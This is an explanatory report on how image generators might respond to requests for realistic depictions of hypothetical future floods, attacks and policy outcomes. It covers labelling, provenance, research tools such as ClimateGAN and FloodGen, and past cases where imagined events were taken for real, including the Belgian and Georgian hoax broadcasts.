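# How generative models should handle requests for photorealistic depictions of hypothetical future events

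## The requests, the possible responses and the terms

A generative model produces new images or video from a text instruction, a source picture or both. Current models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2, can produce photorealistic output, which looks like photographs or camera footage. Some people ask these models to depict a hypothetical future event, meaning something that has not happened but could. They often set the event in an identifiable place, a real location that a viewer can recognise or look up.

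People have ordinary reasons to want realistic pictures of a possible future. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, announced an image tool for Google Earth and suggested that architects use it to show clients an empty lot in Tokyo as a shopping district. Flood engineers and campaigners against a new road have a similar need. But a convincing picture of next year's flood also looks like a picture of a flood today, and strangers may act on a disaster that never happened. How a generator should respond depends on how much good such pictures do, how often and how badly they mislead, and which precautions work.

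### Three families of request

The requests fall roughly into three families: disaster, armed conflict and the outcome of a policy. One invented example of each will do.

- Disaster: "Show the harbour promenade in Hamburg under a metre and a half of water on a winter evening in 2050."
- Armed conflict: "Show the container port of Gdańsk the morning after a missile strike, filmed on a phone from a passing ferry."
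- Policy outcome: "Show Oxford's High Street five years after the city bans private cars."

The requests differ in how far information from outside the generator can determine what the picture should show. For a flood, a calculation can supply the water level. *Forecasting Land Art Under Climate Scenarios* (Cinbarcı and Kalaycıoğlu, 2026) does this for Robert Smithson's *Spiral Jetty*, a 1970 earthwork in Utah's Great Salt Lake. It forecasts the lake's level in 2030 and 2050 under several climate scenarios, then specifies an image generator whose output must match the forecast. If the level is above 4,193 feet, the pixels over the spiral must show water. No comparable calculation settles what a car ban does to a high street. A supporter of the ban would expect trees and café tables, an opponent would expect shuttered shops, and a generator will draw either. A military planner may know what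 a given missile does to a crane, but has to rely on judgement about whether anyone will fire it.

The wording of the Gdańsk request matters too, because "filmed on a phone from a passing ferry" adds very little about the damage but makes the result look much more like eyewitness footage.

### How a generator makes the scene

Many current text-to-image systems are diffusion models (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. In training, developers add random speckle ("noise") to captioned images and have a neural network predict the added noise from the speckled image and its caption. They adjust the network to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the system converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers and starts from pure noise. At each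 step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the current image, and the system removes some of it, until a clear picture is left.

Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so the Hamburg request can produce any number of different floods, and no single one is a forecast. Cinbarcı and Kalaycıoğlu specify 100 pictures for each scenario and year so that a reader can see the spread.

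The other main family, which *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (2026) discusses alongside diffusion models, is the autoregressive models. These build an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it. Both kinds of model combine what they have learned about how Hamburg and flood water look, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the two have ever occurred together. Some products also search the web for reference material. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search can put a real street sign in an image of an incident that never happened.

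A user can also start from an existing photograph. The usual technique is inpainting. The user marks the region to change (the "mask") and types what should go there, and the model fills that region to match the prompt. *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026) frames image editing in general this way. Other systems need no mask and apply the instruction to the whole picture, as *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024) notes. Google's map tool took the user's current view of a place as its starting image. Its instructions, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, include the sample prompt "Show this street with more trees and dedicated bike lanes."

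A user might mask the lower third of a real photograph of the Hamburg promenade and ask a model to fill it with brown water up to the door handles. The façades, lamp posts and shop signs still come from a camera, and a viewer who compares them with a map will find that they match. Only the water, the event the image is meant to show, is invented. Wu and colleagues therefore advise anyone who verifies images to judge the accuracy of the background separately from the truth of the event. Video also requires motion and consistency between frames, and developers have largely adapted the image methods to it.

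### What a generator can do with a request

Five responses are open to a generator, here applied to the port of Gdańsk.

1. Fulfil the request as it stands.
2. Fulfil it with a visible label, in the picture or directly beside it.
3. Change the style, the place or the framing: a charcoal drawing, an unnamed Baltic port, or a view from above with the blast radius drawn in.
4. Ask about the purpose before producing anything.
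5. Refuse.

Some of these responses can be combined. A system could ask what the picture is for, be told it is for a port authority's emergency exercise, and then provide it with a label. The system could not check the answer, but the question might still help an honest user, who may turn out to need a damage map more than a photograph. A system that changes the request can do so openly or silently. A user who asks for Gdańsk and receives a generic port without explanation may not notice the change and may present the image as Gdańsk.

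A refusal is a generator's decision not to provide what the user asked for, and it can come before or after the image is made. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes software that screens the text of a request before generation begins, other software that screens any picture the user has uploaded, and a last check of the finished image before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the newer model keeps the same foundations and adds safeguards. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless or useful requests. For example, a filter that blocked every request pairing "flood" with the name of a city would stop some hoaxes, but it would also block requests from Hamburg's own flood planners.

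### Origin labels and status labels

The word "label" covers two kinds of notice. An origin label indicates how an image was made, usually with the words "AI-generated". A status label indicates what the image represents, for example "simulation: this event has not happened".

An "AI-generated" label on the Gdańsk picture would be accurate, but a viewer who believed it could still conclude that missiles hit Gdańsk last night, because people often illustrate real events. Newspapers print drawings of trials, for example, and broadcasters animate plane crashes. The label "Simulation: no attack on Gdańsk has taken place" rules out that conclusion, and it would work equally well on a scene that a film crew had staged without AI. Wu and colleagues describe a case in China, where the authorities detained the publisher of a video of an invented bridge collapse in Chongqing although the post carried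 an AI-generated label.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, separate process-based labels, which explain how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. In one of their experiments, the process-based wording for an image was "generated using artificial intelligence" and the harm-based wording was "could mislead people". *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) still uses these categories. An origin label is process-based, but a status label does not quite fit the harm-based category, because "this event has not happened" is a statement about the world, which a reader can check, rather than a warning about the effect on viewers. Experiments on harm-based labels therefore apply to status labels only by analogy.

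David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, said in an MIT Sloan article that much AI-generated content isn't misleading, and that much of what does mislead people is made without AI. If the concern is that people will form false beliefs about events, whether content was made with AI is at best a rough guide to whether it will mislead them.

A single notice can state both that a picture is synthetic and what kind of future it shows. Cinbarcı and Kalaycıoğlu want every generated picture of *Spiral Jetty* to bear a permanent mark with the word "synthetic", the name of the model, the satellite archive behind it, and the climate scenario and year it depicts. A hydrologist would understand this at a glance, but a passer-by probably would not know that "IPCC SSP5-8.5" refers to a future of heavy fossil-fuel use in the reports of the UN's climate panel, so the scenario label works only for some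 readers.

Status labels can also become outdated. "This event has not happened" is accurate for Hamburg in 2026, but if a storm surge reaches the promenade in 2031, the notice becomes false and the old picture could pass for footage of the real flood. A date on the notice would keep it accurate, but the picture could still be mistaken for real footage.

### How an honest picture becomes a false one

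A fabricated picture of a current event, such as an explosion in Paris posted as this morning's news, is false from the start. A picture of a hypothetical event is honest because its maker and first audience both know that the event has not happened. But that information usually appears outside the picture, in a caption, a platform's label, the surrounding report or the account that posted it.

Context loss happens when an image is separated from the caption, label or account that explained it. For example, someone might save the Hamburg picture from a consultation document and send it without the surrounding page to a friend, who posts it. A new viewer would assume, as people ordinarily do with photographs, that it shows an event that happened, and would be misled even if nobody had lied. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) dealt with a video of downtown San Francisco under water that had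 an AI label on TikTok and then reached X without it.

Wu and colleagues describe a change in the image's role. A scene image used as an illustration or hypothetical reconstruction may later serve as evidence of a real crisis, and emergency action, news reporting and public judgement can then depend on it. They add that realism alone does not explain the danger, since even a visibly imperfect picture can cause a serious mistake if the recipient trusts the sender or the site. This somewhat weakens the case for relying on a change of style alone.

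The distinction between a hypothetical and a fabrication is of limited use in deciding how a generator should respond. A hoaxer can phrase a request as a "what if", so an honest prompt and a dishonest one may be identical word for word. They differ in what people later do with the file, which is unknown at the time of the request.

### Request, file and circulation

Safeguards can hinder misuse at three points. At the request stage, the company that runs the generator has full control and can block the request, alter it or ask the user about it, but it has only a line or two of text to go on. Safeguards at this stage also depend on a company running the generator. Anyone can download some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, and run them on a private machine, where, as Wu and colleagues note, no hosted moderation applies.

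Besides a visible label, the company can attach provenance metadata to the file, which records what tool made or edited it and when. The main open standard for this metadata is Content Credentials (C2PA), which uses a digital signature to protect the record. The company can also add an invisible watermark, a signal in the pixels or frames that software can detect but people cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* lists both C2PA metadata and invisible watermarking among the model's safeguards. Both concern the file's origin, so neither is a status label.

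Platforms, newsrooms and ordinary users circulate the picture. Harm is easiest to see at this stage, and the maker of the picture has the least influence. The European Commission's guidelines on elections, which *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) discusses, recommend that the largest platforms make sure labelled content keeps its label when others share it on the same platform. The recommendation does not cover content moved from one platform to another.

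Google launched an AI satellite image tool in Google Earth on July 30, 2026, and withdrew it the next day. *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in tests by the news agency AFP, the tool fulfilled requests for floods across Bangladesh, a bomb crater in Russia and a migrant caravan camped at the US-Mexico border. Google's controls on requests were loose, but its controls on the finished images were much tighter. Every image carried a visible and an invisible watermark, Google's instructions ruled out exporting images from Google Earth, and the company told Fortune (2026) that the images did not appear in the main map for other users. People shared screenshots anyway. When Google withdrew the tool, it said that some of those screenshots appeared to violate its policies, but that geospatial professionals had used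 the tool for useful purposes. AFP's tests show what the tool would produce, but not whether its pictures deceived anyone.

### The kinds of evidence

Whether a generator should draw the Gdańsk picture depends partly on facts and partly on values. Several kinds of evidence are relevant to the facts, and they help answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
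|---|---|---|
| Recorded uses | Who has wanted such pictures, and for what | Whether the pictures achieved their purpose |
| Case reports and fact-checks | Whether, and by what route, a picture of an imagined event passed for a real one | How often this happens, and usually which generator made the picture |
| Experiments on viewers | What a picture or a label does to understanding, belief or willingness to share | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it holds in a real social media feed |
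| Technical tests | Whether metadata and watermarks survive cropping, conversion and deliberate attack | Whether viewers notice or understand them |
| Audits of generators | Which requests a given system fulfils or refuses | What follows from either choice, and what the next version will do |
| Written rules and laws | What developers have promised and what the law requires | Whether anyone complies |

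Wu and colleagues describe similar limits in their own sources. They say an incident report confirms one episode but does not show how often such episodes occur, and an experiment's results apply only to the conditions tested until someone repeats it elsewhere.

No row includes the most useful figure, the number of pictures of imagined events that served their purpose and caused no trouble. Nobody outside the companies can count these. Fact-checkers mostly see the pictures that went wrong, while organisations tend to publicise the projects they are pleased with, so case reports and recorded uses are biased in opposite directions and one cannot simply compare them.

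## How researchers, governments and campaigns have used such images

Researchers were adding imaginary floods to photographs of real streets before text-to-image generators were widely available. People tend to think of climate change as remote in time and place, and *ClimateGAN* (Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that pictures of the effects make it feel closer. The team wanted a website where visitors could enter an address and see its Google Street View photograph altered to show a flood.

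### A flood at any address

The system's name refers to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method than the diffusion models described above. In a GAN, developers train two networks together. One produces pictures, and the other classifies pictures as real or generated. Training pushes the first to produce pictures that the second misclassifies.

The team began with CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections of photographs, in this case dry streets and flooded ones. It learns to convert pictures in both directions, and training penalises it when a picture converted there and back differs from the original. But it alters the whole picture, when only the water should change, and nobody needed the conversion from flooded to dry. So the team split the job between two models, a Masker that predicts where water would stand and a Painter that draws it:

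1. The Masker takes in a street photograph and estimates how far away each part of the scene is and what each pixel shows (road, building, car, person, sky and so on).
2. From the photograph and those two estimates, it marks every pixel as under water or dry. The result is the mask.
3. The Painter receives the photograph with the masked area blanked out and fills the gap with water, matching its colour and reflections to the sky and buildings.
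4. The software copies the original photograph back over everything outside the mask.

In symbols, if x is the photograph, m is the mask (1 for water, 0 for dry), P is the Painter, ε is random noise and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, the finished picture is

P(ε, (1 − m) ⊙ x) ⊙ m + x ⊙ (1 − m).

The second term is step 4, which leaves the real street in place around the invented water, as in the Hamburg example.

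Training the Masker was difficult because hardly anyone photographs the same street from the same spot before and during a flood. The team therefore built a virtual world of 1.5 square kilometres in the game engine Unity, with skyscrapers, suburbs and hills, and flooded it with about a metre of water. They captured some 20,000 images from 2,000 viewpoints and recorded the exact depth and contents of every scene. They also trained the Masker on 5,540 photographs of real dry scenes. No correct masks existed for these, so the team used indirect signals, such as a penalty whenever the mask left out something that another model had identified as ground. They trained the Painter separately on 1,200 photographs of real floods.

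To test the Masker, the team labelled every pixel of 180 Street View images by hand. The Masker had to mark anything less than half a metre above the ground as flooded and anything above 1.5 metres as dry, and either answer was acceptable in between. The main score was the share of pixels that it got wrong. Five of the six training techniques reduced that share, with 99% confidence, but the most useful one did so by only about seven pixels in every 10,000.

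Paid raters judged the finished pictures by comparing two floods made from the same photograph, one by ClimateGAN and the other by one of five alternatives, and choosing the one that looked more like an actual flood. They preferred ClimateGAN to all five by a clear margin. CycleGAN, one of the alternatives, sometimes produced an image that looked more like a wet road than a flood.

Both tests measure only whether the water looks right, not whether the place could flood. The system works only from the photograph, without data on rivers, tides or height above sea level, so it can depict a flooded house on a hilltop. Users also cannot choose the depth of the water. A street photograph gives only relative heights, and Schmidt and colleagues knew of no dataset of street scenes that would let them convert these to metres.

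### Tying the water to a forecast

Lütjens, Leshchinskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Physically-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Coastal Flood Visualization*, addressed the hilltop problem for images of land seen from above. Their GAN takes a satellite image and a flood map, and draws water where the map shows flooding. The map comes from SLOSH, the US National Weather Service's storm surge model, which uses a hurricane's pressure, size, speed and track to calculate how high it would push the sea. The map combines several thousand runs with hypothetical hurricanes and marks each patch of land as wet or dry. The researchers call an image physically consistent if its water covers the same area as the flooding on the map, within a margin.

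The researchers trained the GAN on about 3,000 pairs of satellite images taken before and after real floods, including those from Hurricanes Harvey and Florence. They measured physical consistency by intersection over union, the area that is wet in both the generated image and the reference divided by the area that is wet in either. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

Without a flood map, the GAN scored 0.226, and in one example it flooded the entire scene. With the map, it scored 0.553 in the paper's text and 0.502 in its results table. On a separate measure of visual realism, where lower is better, the two versions were close, at 0.293 and 0.265. By that measure the wrong flood looked almost as realistic as the right one, so a viewer cannot tell from an image's realism whether someone has done the calculation.

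Even a good calculation has a limited resolution. Each cell of the storm surge map is 30 metres across, while a pixel in the satellite images covers about half a metre, so one wet-or-dry value has to serve for about 3,600 pixels. When the researchers gave the GAN maps that coarse, its score fell to 0.365. Simply colouring the wet cells brown scored 0.361. (Small differences mean little here anyway, because the software that outlined the water for scoring managed only 0.343 against outlines drawn by hand.)

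The brown overlay is ugly, but its blocky edges show how coarse the forecast is. The GAN replaces the blocks with a natural shoreline that may run between two particular houses, so a homeowner who searched the picture for a familiar roof would be relying on a detail that the generator invented. The same applies to the Hamburg promenade. A forecast might support "between one and two metres", but a photorealistic picture has to show the water at one exact height.

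Publicity for the research was less cautious than the 2021 paper, which states that the images are synthetic and that people should use them only as a communication aid. Chu (2024) reported in MIT News that the images around Houston matched the forecast flood "pixel by pixel", a much stronger claim than the 2021 scores support. Dava Newman, one of the researchers, hoped to get the tools to local decision-makers.

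A second version of the method depicts the outcome of a tree-planting policy. Given a satellite image and a map of where the trees would go, it generates an image of the area with the forest in place. The map determines the extent of the forest, much as the surge model determines the extent of the flooding.

### FloodGen and FloodVision

FloodGen, which BetaNYC (2024) launched in New York, gave neighbourhood campaigners this kind of picture. BetaNYC's staff chose ten flood-prone areas across the city's five boroughs, based on hazards, disadvantaged communities and nearby transit, schools and hospitals. Visitors can switch a street view between no flooding, minor flooding (under 0.4 inches), moderate flooding (up to 12 inches) and major flooding (over 12 inches). The software is a CycleGAN that the staff adapted to handle different flood heights and street elevations.

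BetaNYC took several precautions against misuse of its website, *FloodGen*. Every generated picture has a FloodGen logo in the bottom-right corner, and the site has a page on how to identify AI-generated images. BetaNYC also says the pictures' "surreal" qualities, such as clear skies, calm, debris-free water, and distortion where water meets objects, help convey urgency without causing panic.

These precautions are weaker than they sound. A logo identifies the tool only to people who already know it, and a stranger might take it for a news site's mark. The surreal qualities are partly defects of an old generator, and BetaNYC is looking for partners to improve it.

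BetaNYC also describes its images inconsistently. Its announcement properly states that the imagery "does not predict future events" and should not be taken for a past flood. But its website calls the same pictures images of "predicted flooding", and one of BetaNYC's stated aims is to "create evidence" for communities seeking money for flood protection. Images that do not predict flooding are weak evidence for a grant application, though they could fairly illustrate a flood map included with them.

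FloodVision, from the American research and communication organisation Climate Central, uses more complete measurements than Schmidt and colleagues had. According to Climate Central, its vehicles carry four cameras and photograph both sides of a street. Staff combine the images with lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of light, and with GPS elevation data. This gives them the absolute heights that Schmidt and colleagues lacked, so they can show water at a chosen level on a particular building. Climate Central's *FloodVision* page describes the results as "science-based augmented-reality visualizations" of specific locations. Anyone who reads that will understand that the water is simulated, but the images can be shared without the page.

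### Tokyo's eruption

Mount Fuji last erupted in 1707. An expert gave Euronews (2025) a good reason to simulate the next eruption: nobody remembers the last one, the visual record amounts to a painting, and people struggle to relate pictures of Mount St Helens to their own volcano.

On August 22, 2025, the governor of Tokyo presented two videos made with generative AI, one on the damage that ash from an eruption of Mount Fuji would do and one on precautions. The press conference slides are titled *富士山噴火降灰への備え* ("Preparing for ashfall from an eruption of Mount Fuji", Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2025). Live Science's *See what would happen to Tokyo if Mount Fuji erupted* (2025) describes the damage video, in which a woman in the street gets a phone alert before ash grounds planes, stops trains, brings down power lines and blocks sewers. At the end, parents show their child a well-stocked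 pantry. The narration is conditional in places. Tokyo Weekender quotes a line saying that ash "may" arrive within one to two hours, depending on the wind, the weather and the size of the eruption.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government uses both kinds of label on *If Mount Fuji were to erupt*, the website that hosts the videos. It discloses that the videos were made with generative AI, and it notes beside the ashfall figures that the scenario is only an example, not a prediction. It also identifies the scenario as the model case in which Tokyo suffers most, with 2 to 10 centimetres of ash or more in most wards. That last point is easy to miss, and people who see only the video are not told how its scenario compares with the others.

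Associated Press' *An AI simulation of a Mount Fuji eruption* (2025) quotes a hospital employee, Shinichiro Kariya, who asked whether there were signs of an eruption and why officials were suddenly bringing this up. Kariya knew that Fuji had not erupted but suspected that the government knew something, which is not the kind of confusion fact-checkers usually deal with. The Tokyo government said that there were no such signs, and the Associated Press linked the release to Volcanic Disaster Preparedness Day. Another resident, Hiromi Ooki, planned to buy emergency supplies the next day and thought that a little fear might be a good thing. Ogura and Lau's *Japan releases AI-generated Mount Fuji eruption video* reports that some people on X called the approach alarmist.

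Japan's national government released its own Fuji film that week without relying on an AI generator for its scenes. The Cabinet Office's *富士山の大規模噴火と広域降灰の影響* (roughly, "A major eruption of Mount Fuji and the effects of widespread ash") combines computer graphics with real footage. The real footage shows what ash does, but mixing it with graphics makes it harder to tell which parts of the film are imaginary.

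### An air raid on Paris

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian parliament's Twitter account posted a film in which a woman poses in front of the Eiffel Tower as bombs hit it. Jets fly over, sirens sound, and buildings burn. The film ends with the words "Just think if this were to happen in another European capital" and a plea from President Zelensky to close the sky over Ukraine or supply fighter jets. The post had more than 2.2 million views, according to VERIFY, an American fact-checking service. Ukrinform's *Information Policy Ministry releases video* shows that a government ministry also distributed the film.

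The director Olias Barco and the producer Jean-Charles Lévy made the film unpaid, with computer graphics, and sent it to people they knew in Ukraine in the hope that it would spread. Many people wrongly assumed that Ukraine had commissioned it. The Connexion's *War in Ukraine* reports that Barco told Le Monde he wanted to present Parisian monuments in the filming style of social media, to show that this could happen to Paris. The invented Gdańsk request includes the same style, "filmed on a phone". Barco had an honest reason for choosing this style, but it also made the film easy to misuse.

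Within days, people on TikTok, YouTube and Facebook were presenting a shorter cut as a real Russian attack. The news agency AFP, in a fact-check republished by BOOM, found one Indonesian-language post with the words "EIFFEL TOWER BOMBARDED" across the picture. The explanation came at the end of the original, so cutting the clip short removed it. The misleading posts AFP found had about 18,000 views in total, less than 1% of the audience for the parliament's post, though AFP may not have found them all. The film later went viral again during riots in France, and The Quint, an Indian news site, explained that the bombing was not real.

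The film did some of its damage without fooling anyone. One person quoted by The Connexion understood the film but said it made them suspicious of war images in the news. AFP also covered posts in Serbian that presented the film as proof that Ukrainian officials fabricate footage.

### Political futures

The Republican National Committee released a 30-second advertisement on April 25, 2023, about an hour after President Biden announced his campaign for re-election. According to Press Herald (2023), a voice asks, "What if the weakest president we've ever had were reelected?" The advertisement then shows a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, shuttered shops after 500 banks have failed, a crowd of migrants crossing a river, and troops on the outskirts of a closed San Francisco, while invented news reports play on the soundtrack.

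Small white text in the upper left corner of the Republican attack ad read "Built entirely with AI imagery". This told viewers how the images were made, but not whether troops had gone into San Francisco. Viewers could tell that the scenes were hypothetical from the ad's opening question and its YouTube caption, which The Verge's *Republicans respond to Biden reelection announcement with AI-generated attack ad* (2023) quotes as presenting a look at the country's "possible future". A five-second clip of the troops would keep the corner text but lose the question and the caption.

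Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Press Herald that the advertisement framed its scenes as hypothetical and followed some responsible principles, but that the disclosure "could have been more prominent". He also thought the committee could have made the advertisement without AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023) reports that within days a member of Congress had introduced a bill to require disclosure in political advertisements.

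An AI video from February 2025 depicted the outcome of President Trump's proposal to take over Gaza, empty it of its inhabitants and turn it into a "Riviera of the Middle East". The filmmakers Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen made it in eight hours while trying out a new product. NPR's *Trump’s social media video garners pushback from Arabs and Muslims* describes children running out of rubble into a world of palm trees and luxury buildings, a towering golden statue of Trump, and Trump and the Israeli prime minister sunbathing.

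According to Fortune (2025), Avital and Vromen first showed the video to close friends, who all understood it as satire. Vromen posted it online and deleted it a few hours later. On February 25 Trump shared it on his Truth Social network with no explanation. Avital said that satire depends on the context people bring to it and that "here there was no context" (reprinted in The Jerusalem Post).

Presumably few viewers thought the statue existed. But they could not tell whether the maker of the image was mocking the plan or promoting it, and the label "simulation: this event has not happened" would not have helped them. When a picture shows a disputed policy, people need to know who made it and why, as well as whether it is real.

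Residents now make such pictures too. *People can't stop AI-generating visions of San Francisco* (Pho, 2026) calls AI images a strange new medium for the city's decades-old argument between YIMBYs, who want more building, and NIMBYs, who oppose it in their own neighbourhoods.

### Where the explanation went, and what it achieved

All these pictures, except the Gaza video as Trump posted it, reached their first audience with some explanation. But the makers mostly stated that the scene was hypothetical in places where the statement would be lost when the picture was copied or clipped. These statements were on BetaNYC's website, on the Tokyo government's website, in a YouTube caption and in the last seconds of the Paris film. The marks inside the frame, FloodGen's logo and the Republican corner text, show only where the pictures came from. If this is typical, a generator that labelled the picture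 itself as hypothetical would be doing more than even careful makers usually do.

The examples also suggest that refusals would most affect people such as neighbourhood groups or San Francisco residents with opinions about a tower block, who usually have neither the skills nor the budget to make such images without a generative model. Barco and Lévy had the skills to make their film with computer graphics, and Japan's Cabinet Office had the budget.

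There is little evidence that the pictures achieved their purpose. Climate Central writes that photorealistic images of future impacts draw a "significant response" in awareness, concern and action, but it is judging its own work. Tokyo officials told the Associated Press that they had received no complaints from residents, but this does not show what effect the pictures had on the public, if any.

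Schmidt and colleagues began an experiment with psychologists in which all participants read a text about flood risk. One group saw no image, a second saw a generic flooded house, and a third saw their own address as flooded by ClimateGAN. In preliminary results, people who saw their own homes under water were more likely to regard climate change as a real threat to their livelihood and more likely to act, though the paper gives no figures. No group saw an ordinary flood map of their address, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a photorealistic picture from the effect of learning about one's own street. ClimateGAN can also show flooding at any address, so some participants may have become more worried about water that could never reach them.

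## Cases in which imagined events were taken for real ones

After someone cut off its ending, people took the film of Paris under bombardment for a report of a real air raid. Something similar has since happened with AI-generated clips, and it is often harder to find out who made them or why.

### A flood in San Francisco and waves at Gordon's Bay

On November 25, 2026, a TikTok account called TripUnfiltered posted a clip of a flooded street in downtown San Francisco, near the Transamerica Pyramid. The post carried TikTok's notice "contains AI-generated media". On November 30 an account on X posted the clip with the words "Downtown San Francisco this is just the beginning". The next day Lead Stories published a fact-check, which found no established news outlet reporting a flood near the pyramid. A business sign and a street sign in the clip were too blurred to read, and Hive Moderation,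 a program that detects AI output, gave a 99.6% likelihood that the clip was AI-generated.

The maker, TripUnfiltered, may have wanted to illustrate sea-level rise or only to get views. The wording on X is also ambiguous, since "this is just the beginning" could be a remark about that day's flood or a prediction. Lead Stories treated it as a claim about a real flood, as most readers probably would. The case is therefore good evidence that a synthetic flood in a recognisable place can lose its label within five days, but weaker evidence about pictures of hypothetical events, because nobody can tell whether this was meant as one.

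The other recent example comes from South Africa. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026) is about a clip that an account called BNS Media posted on Threads on November 23. The caption, written like a news agency report, described waves surging over the beachfront and "raising concerns over potential flooding". Lead Stories found a copy posted on TikTok three days earlier, with the same "AI-generated" notice as the San Francisco clip. The Gordon's Bay clip shows cars on top of houses, no people, and water that gathers around buildings without damaging them. But a spring tide had threatened property and vehicles there in September 2023, so residents had some reason to believe the clip.

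BNS Media had also added its own watermark and text to the video. TikTok's accurate notice appeared only on TikTok, so the only marks in the video itself came from BNS Media, which presented the waves as news. Lead Stories does not mention anyone who acted on either clip.

### Belgium, 2006

For imagined events whose makers' purposes are known, and whose effects somebody measured, the best cases are older and come from television.

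At 8.21pm on December 13, 2006, RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, interrupted a current-affairs programme with a fictional report that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country, was declaring independence. The usual newsreader presented it from the usual studio, and political reporters whom viewers knew from the real news spoke from the royal palace and the Flemish parliament. One of them announced that Belgium had just ceased to exist. Jäckel and Pauly (2009), in *Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion*, explain that the programme's author, Philippe Dutilleul, wanted a public debate about the country's possible break-up and thought a conventional documentary would only repeat what people had seen before.

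RTBF's legal department had objected to the project, and Dutilleul reluctantly accepted an instruction to signal at the start that it was fiction. The resulting caption lasted three seconds and read "Ceci n'est peut-être pas une fiction" ("This is perhaps not a fiction"), a joke on Magritte's painting of a pipe that is "not a pipe". Taken literally, it suggests the report might be true. The caption returned for ten seconds at a time from the 28th minute, and from about the 33rd a permanent banner read "Ceci est une fiction" ("This is a fiction").

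Some 351,000 people were watching when RTBF broke into the programme, and 670,000 about forty minutes later. At least 319,000 of the later audience, nearly half, had therefore tuned in too late to see the opening caption.

Viewers mostly tried to check whether the report was true. Around 8.45pm landline operators recorded 46% more calls than on a comparable Wednesday, and mobile calls rose by 50% in the next 15 minutes. Between 8pm and 9pm visits to RTBF's website tripled, and visits to the newspaper Le Soir's quadrupled. A call centre that RTBF had set up took 31,368 calls. The Mail & Guardian's *Embassies and public duped by Belgian TV hoax* (2006) quotes the chair of the Senate, Anne-Marie Lizin, on ambassadors who also wanted to know what to tell their capitals. A few Flemish nationalists gathered happily outside their parliament and a handful of people demonstrated for national unity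 at the palace, but Jäckel and Pauly found no mass panic.

The number of people who believed the report is uncertain. In RTBF's text-message poll, 89% of respondents had believed it for at least some time, 5% had seen through it at once, and 5% had believed it to the end. Only people who stayed for the studio debate afterwards took part, so the poll does not represent the whole audience.

After 38 complaints, the broadcasting regulator examined the programme. CSA's *Décision du 4 juillet 2007* (2007) rejected most of the charges, including the one that RTBF had violated its duty of objectivity. It upheld a narrower charge based on RTBF's internal rules, which required journalists always to present fiction as fiction to prevent any reasonable confusion. The regulator found that RTBF had not done this "constantly and sufficiently clearly" (in translation). RTBF's board had already conceded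 that the programme should have carried a much clearer notice from the start. The penalty was a warning, which RTBF had to read out before its evening news three times.

The deception did some of what Dutilleul wanted. In an Ipsos poll of French-speaking Belgians, 53% called the programme a bad idea, but 91% felt it had made them more aware of the issue. Jäckel and Pauly counted articles in Le Soir about relations between the two communities, leaving out any that dealt only with the broadcast. Coverage jumped to 25 articles that week and stayed above its earlier level for months, but had fallen back by the June 2007 election. In the first days, however, the press mostly argued about the hoax. A clearer label might have reduced RTBF's audience, which did shrink after the banner went up, but it would also have removed the controversy that drew attention away from the issue Dutilleul cared about.

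### Georgia, 2010

Imedi, a private Georgian channel with national coverage, gave its viewers a plainer notice than RTBF did but caused far more alarm. According to Civil Georgia's *Fake Report on Renewed War Triggers Panic, Anger on Imedi TV* (2010), shortly before 8pm on March 13, 2010, a presenter introduced "a simulated, special bulletin" about how events might develop if the country did not unite against Russia's plans. That introduction was an accurate status label, as this report uses the term.

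Then, at Imedi's usual news hour, the regular newsreader opened what looked like a normal bulletin. For half an hour it reported that Russian tanks were advancing on Tbilisi, that aircraft had bombed the airport, and that President Saakashvili was dead. Imedi put no label on the screen to show that the bulletin was invented. It used archive pictures, including one of President Obama with the caption "live" and a false voiceover in Georgian. A careful viewer could have noticed that the newsreader referred to unrest on June 7, nearly three months in the future. Many people believed the bulletin, especially those who had missed the beginning.

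Mobile phone networks failed for several minutes as people called one another. Global Voices' *Georgia mock news report causes panic* (2010) describes queues at grocery shops, cash machines and petrol stations, and reports that some villagers near the conflict zone fled into the forests. The newsreader had announced queues at petrol stations as part of the invented story. Voice of America (2010), citing local media, reported a record number of emergency calls, as well as several heart attacks and cases of fainting. Officials said nobody had died. Nobody seems to have established that the broadcast caused the heart attacks, but the timing makes it plausible.

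About an hour after the bulletin, the president's spokesperson came to the studio and said there should have been a caption on the screen. Imedi then showed a caption continuously, with an apology. The media freedom representative of the OSCE (2010), the European security organisation, called the episode "irresponsible journalism".

The Georgian audience had more to fear than the Belgian one. Russia and Georgia had fought a war 19 months earlier, and the sensible response to approaching tanks is to leave at once. A constitutional crisis leaves time to call a newspaper to check. The difference in harm is therefore probably due more to the subject than to the labelling. Imedi's labelling mistake was to give the notice only once, aloud, so people who tuned in later missed it.

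The comparison with AI clips is imperfect because both broadcasters presented their scenarios with the authority of a real newsroom, which TripUnfiltered does not have. But anyone can now easily imitate part of that authority, as BNS Media did with a logo and a caption.

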